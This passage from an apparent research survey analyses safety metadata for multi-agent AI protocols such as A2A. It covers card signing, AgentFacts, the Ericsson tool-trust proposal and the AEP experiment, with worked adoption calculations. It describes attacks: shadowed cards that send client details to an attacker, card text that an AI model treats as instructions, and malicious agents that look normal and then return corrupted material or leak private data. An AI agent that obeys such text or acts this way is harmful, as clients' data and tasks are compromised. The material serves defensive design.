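Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address for requests. A planner that used the copy would send its client's details to the attacker. Ghumare notes that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish its identity. The hotel's signature would not match the altered copy, but the attacker could replace it with their own. A signature may include a link to the key that verifies it, so the attacker's signature would pass unless the planner also confirmed that the key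 belonged to the hotel.

An attacker who can replace the card can also remove the signature, and A2A, like Web Bot Auth, gives operators no way to announce that they always sign.

In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must turn on card signing and card verification separately (AG2's *Card Signing*). The specification lets operators leave cards unsigned, yet advises clients to verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The verification tool that Ghumare demonstrates raises an error when a card has no signature. A developer who turns it on therefore goes from accepting every unsigned card to rejecting them all, unless they write a rule for something in between.

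### Proposals to add safety fields

A2A's designers expected other standards to fill some of these gaps. When Google donated the protocol, it listed agent identity, governance policy, security and reputation as topics for complementary standards.

*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a much broader record, modelled on food nutrition labels. It has ten categories, including the underlying model, permissions, legal compliance, performance and suppliers, and it can hold the contents of an A2A card. Different authorities sign the parts they are competent to check. In Grogan's example, a financial company considers hiring an agent that prepares regulatory reports. A compliance consultancy, a cybersecurity firm and the agent's developer have all signed its record. Each entry has its own expiry period, so a performance figure can expire sooner than a compliance certificate.

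These signatures would be attestations, which are stronger evidence than a card's self-declarations. But AgentFacts puts safety evaluations in the category for the underlying model, so the operator of a booking agent could report excellent tests of the model and none of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues found the same gap in developers' documents. Operators may also fill in only some categories, so they can adopt AgentFacts without disclosing anything about safety.

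The authorities could have the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe if the agents they certify pay them. Grogan would let each receiver decide which authorities to believe. That would help receivers who know which authorities are strict, but website visitors seem to have been slow to learn which privacy seals were strict.

### Cards that mislead their readers

A mail server reads an SPF record with fixed rules, but an AI model interprets the free text in an agent card. An operator can therefore write a description that the model treats as an instruction or as a reason to prefer that agent, even if the card is correctly signed. An agent with no card cannot influence the model this way before they make contact.

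Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether other AI models could screen cards first. They ran nine models on the 310 public cards, 28 of which their annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 and 14 of the 282 benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 129 benign ones. If a planner screened cards with Claude Haiku 4.5 but also dealt with agents that had no card, an honest operator would be safer publishing nothing.

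The screening model in their design has no tools or memory, so text that fools it cannot make it act. Receivers could also reduce the risk by having ordinary software check signatures, dates and test scores, and by keeping free text away from the model that makes the decision. This is easier if safety information has its own fields.

### Accept, refuse or restrict

Whether receivers need a default for agents that publish no safety metadata depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A single organisation that runs every agent can require safety metadata. Several organisations that share a platform can write the requirement into its rules. On the open internet, no central authority can impose a requirement, so each receiver has to choose how to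 treat agents that publish none.

It can accept them, refuse them, or deal with them on restricted terms, such as a spending cap or human approval. Return to the thousand participants of whom 50 are bad and never disclose, with a bad deal costing ten times what a good one brings (V). Suppose restrictions preserve 60% of the value of a good deal and reduce the loss from a bad one by 90%. The receiver's total from dealing with all the silent participants would then be:

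| Good participants that disclose | Accept | Restrict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +260V | +406V | 0 |
| 50% | −25V | +235V | 0 |
| 80% | −310V | +64V | 0 |
| 98% | −481V | −39V | 0 |

Restricting silent participants is better than fully accepting or refusing them until about 91% of good participants disclose. A receiver that can only accept or refuse should switch to refusing them once 47% disclose. Restriction also leaves more room for error in estimating how likely a silent participant is to be bad. It beats refusal as long as that probability is below 37.5%, whereas full acceptance beats refusal only below 9.1%.

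The result depends on whether the restriction limits the kind of harm the agent would cause. A spending cap limits theft from the client's payment card, but it doesn't stop the booking agent from selling the client's name and travel dates. If restrictions halved the loss instead of cutting it by 90%, the total at 20% adoption would fall to 206V, less than the receiver would get by accepting everyone.

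Restriction also puts less pressure on non-adopters than refusal does. In the earlier example, a participant adopted once the receivers refusing it accounted for more than 5% of its business. If receivers instead offer terms under which a silent participant loses 40% of the value of its business with them, they must account for more than 12.5% of its business before it adopts.

### What refusal costs a caller

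Refusal is most expensive when a task needs several agents. Suppose a trip involves a flight, a hotel and insurance, with ten possible providers for each. If each provider adopts independently with probability a, a caller that deals only with adopters can fill all three steps with probability:

(1 − (1 − a)^10)^3

The part inside the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the ten providers for a step has adopted.

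| Adoption | Chance of filling three steps | Chance of filling ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |
| 30% | 92% | 75% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99% |

At 10% adoption, the strict caller fails to arrange 72% of its trips. When it can fill a step, about 59% of the time it has only one candidate and cannot compare prices or quality. A caller that prefers adopters but falls back on agents that publish nothing, under restricted terms, could arrange every trip, using such agents for about one step in three.

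Once 50% of providers have adopted agent cards, this caller loses almost nothing by refusing providers that publish nothing, even if most of those providers are still honest, because it has alternatives. Most of the loss falls on the honest providers it turns away.

The calculation assumes that providers decide independently, which they may not. Suppose all ten hotel agents run on one platform that adopts for all of them or none, and the same is true of the flight agents on a second platform and the insurance agents on a third. At 10% adoption, the chance of filling all three steps would fall from 28% to 0.1%. Platforms can raise adoption quickly, but until they act, whole categories of service may have no adopters.

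### Whether partial adoption can weaken safety

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), written by employees of the network equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a system of graded trust for phone networks. In its main example, one vendor's AI agent relies on another vendor's tool for recommended antenna settings. If the tool starts to give bad advice, its owner may notice and limit its use internally, while the other vendor's agent keeps following its advice.

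Under the proposal, each vendor would publish a score from 0 to 100 for each of its tools, along with one of several states.

| State | When a tool enters it, by default | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | When it is new | Can include making changes, under closer monitoring |
| Trusted | After a successful trial of at least a week | Everything |
| Monitored | Score falls below 70 | Everything, under closer monitoring |
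| Restricted | Score falls below 50 | Read data only |
| Revoked | Score falls below 20 | Nothing |

A tool whose vendor does not take part has no score. The network's operator would treat it as Learning or Monitored, and agents could also apply a configurable minimum trust level, for example 50. Sharma and colleagues conclude that "partial compliance cannot weaken safety for compliant vendors". They reason that unknown tools get cautious treatment and that the rules for compliant vendors' tools work the same way whoever else takes part.

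The second reason is correct but proves little, because the theorem shows only that tools move between states along permitted paths, not that they do no harm. One rule is that a Trusted tool cannot become Restricted without first being Monitored, normally for 24 hours. This guards against hasty judgement, but it may let a tool that its owner knows is faulty keep its power to make changes for a day.

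The first reason is doubtful because both default states can leave an unknown tool able to change the network. A minimum of 50 does not solve this, since a score of 50 corresponds to Monitored. If a vendor honestly reports a score of 45, its tool will lose that power, while a vendor with an equally poor tool may keep it by not taking part. Treating unknown tools as Restricted would remove this advantage, but the proposal does not list that option.

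Dependencies create another gap. When a compliant vendor's tool deteriorates, the system lowers the scores of other tools that rely on it. It makes no such adjustment when an unknown tool deteriorates, so a compliant tool that relies on an unknown one can keep a high score while its own advice gets worse, at least until its owner notices the effects.

The argument also depends on compliant vendors reporting honestly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have reasons to understate problems with their own tools and exaggerate problems with competitors' tools. They suggest signed evidence and outside auditors as future work.

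It is easier to defend the weaker claim that partial adoption leaves compliant vendors no worse off than having no shared system, provided they do not become less careful because of it. Sharma and colleagues simulated the full system and alternatives to it, but not partial adoption. Using assumed delays, they counted how often agents used a faulty tool in ways that affected services before anyone contained the problem. The average was 7.71 with no trust system, 3.82 when each vendor monitored only its own tools, 3.24 with private warnings between pairs of vendors, and 3.01 with the shared standard. A vendor that rejects the standard but agrees to send private warnings could therefore provide much of the benefit, although separate agreements become burdensome as the number of vendors grows.

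### Experiments with honest and malicious agents

In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated network in which some agents were malicious. The Agent Exchange Protocol (AEP) is their system for agents with different owners. Agents that use it keep signed records of past exchanges, avoid partners with bad records, and check material before sending or accepting it.

The experiment used coding tasks in a medium-sized network and made 0%, 10% or 40% of the agents malicious. Malicious agents behaved normally while others were looking for partners, then returned plausible but corrupted material. Wang and colleagues compared AEP with ordinary A2A and with a system that broadcasts requests to every agent the sender knows. They also tested both A2A and the broadcast system with a separate AI safety filter. They measured how much of the task score each system lost compared with a network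 without malicious agents, and how often agents contacted malicious partners early and late in the run.

| System | Score lost, 10% malicious | Score lost, 40% malicious | Malicious contact rate at 40%, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 1.7% | 100% | 33%, 33% |
| A2A with filter | 35.7% | 50% | 33%, 33% |
| Broadcast | 0% | 35% | 40%, 40% |
| Broadcast with filter | 0% | 30% | 40%, 40% |
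| AEP | 0% | 3.5% | 50%, 0% |

AEP's agents started with the most malicious contacts and ended with none. Checking agent cards would not have achieved this, because the malicious agents looked normal until they started work. The improvement depends on attackers keeping the same identity.

The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Adding the filter to A2A made the loss much larger when 10% of agents were malicious, perhaps because the filter blocked useful material or because the samples were small. The main comparisons used only six ordinary tasks per run.

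In another test, Wang and colleagues removed AEP's safety checks, which the receiver runs itself. The success rate of attempts to insert malicious material rose from 0% to 100%, and the share of private items that leaked rose from 0% to 35.6%. A receiver can check incoming material and limit what it sends even if its partner has published nothing.

The experiment varied how many agents were malicious, not how many disclosed safety information, so it does not test the three defaults. A direct test could hold the malicious share at 10% and set disclosure among honest agents at 10%, 50% and 90%. Malicious agents would either never disclose, disclose as often as honest ones, or disclose more often. Each combination would be run with callers accepting, refusing and restricting agents that disclose nothing, and the test would measure completed tasks and harm. Runs in which malicious agents disclose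 more often than honest ones, a case of adverse selection, would be the most revealing.
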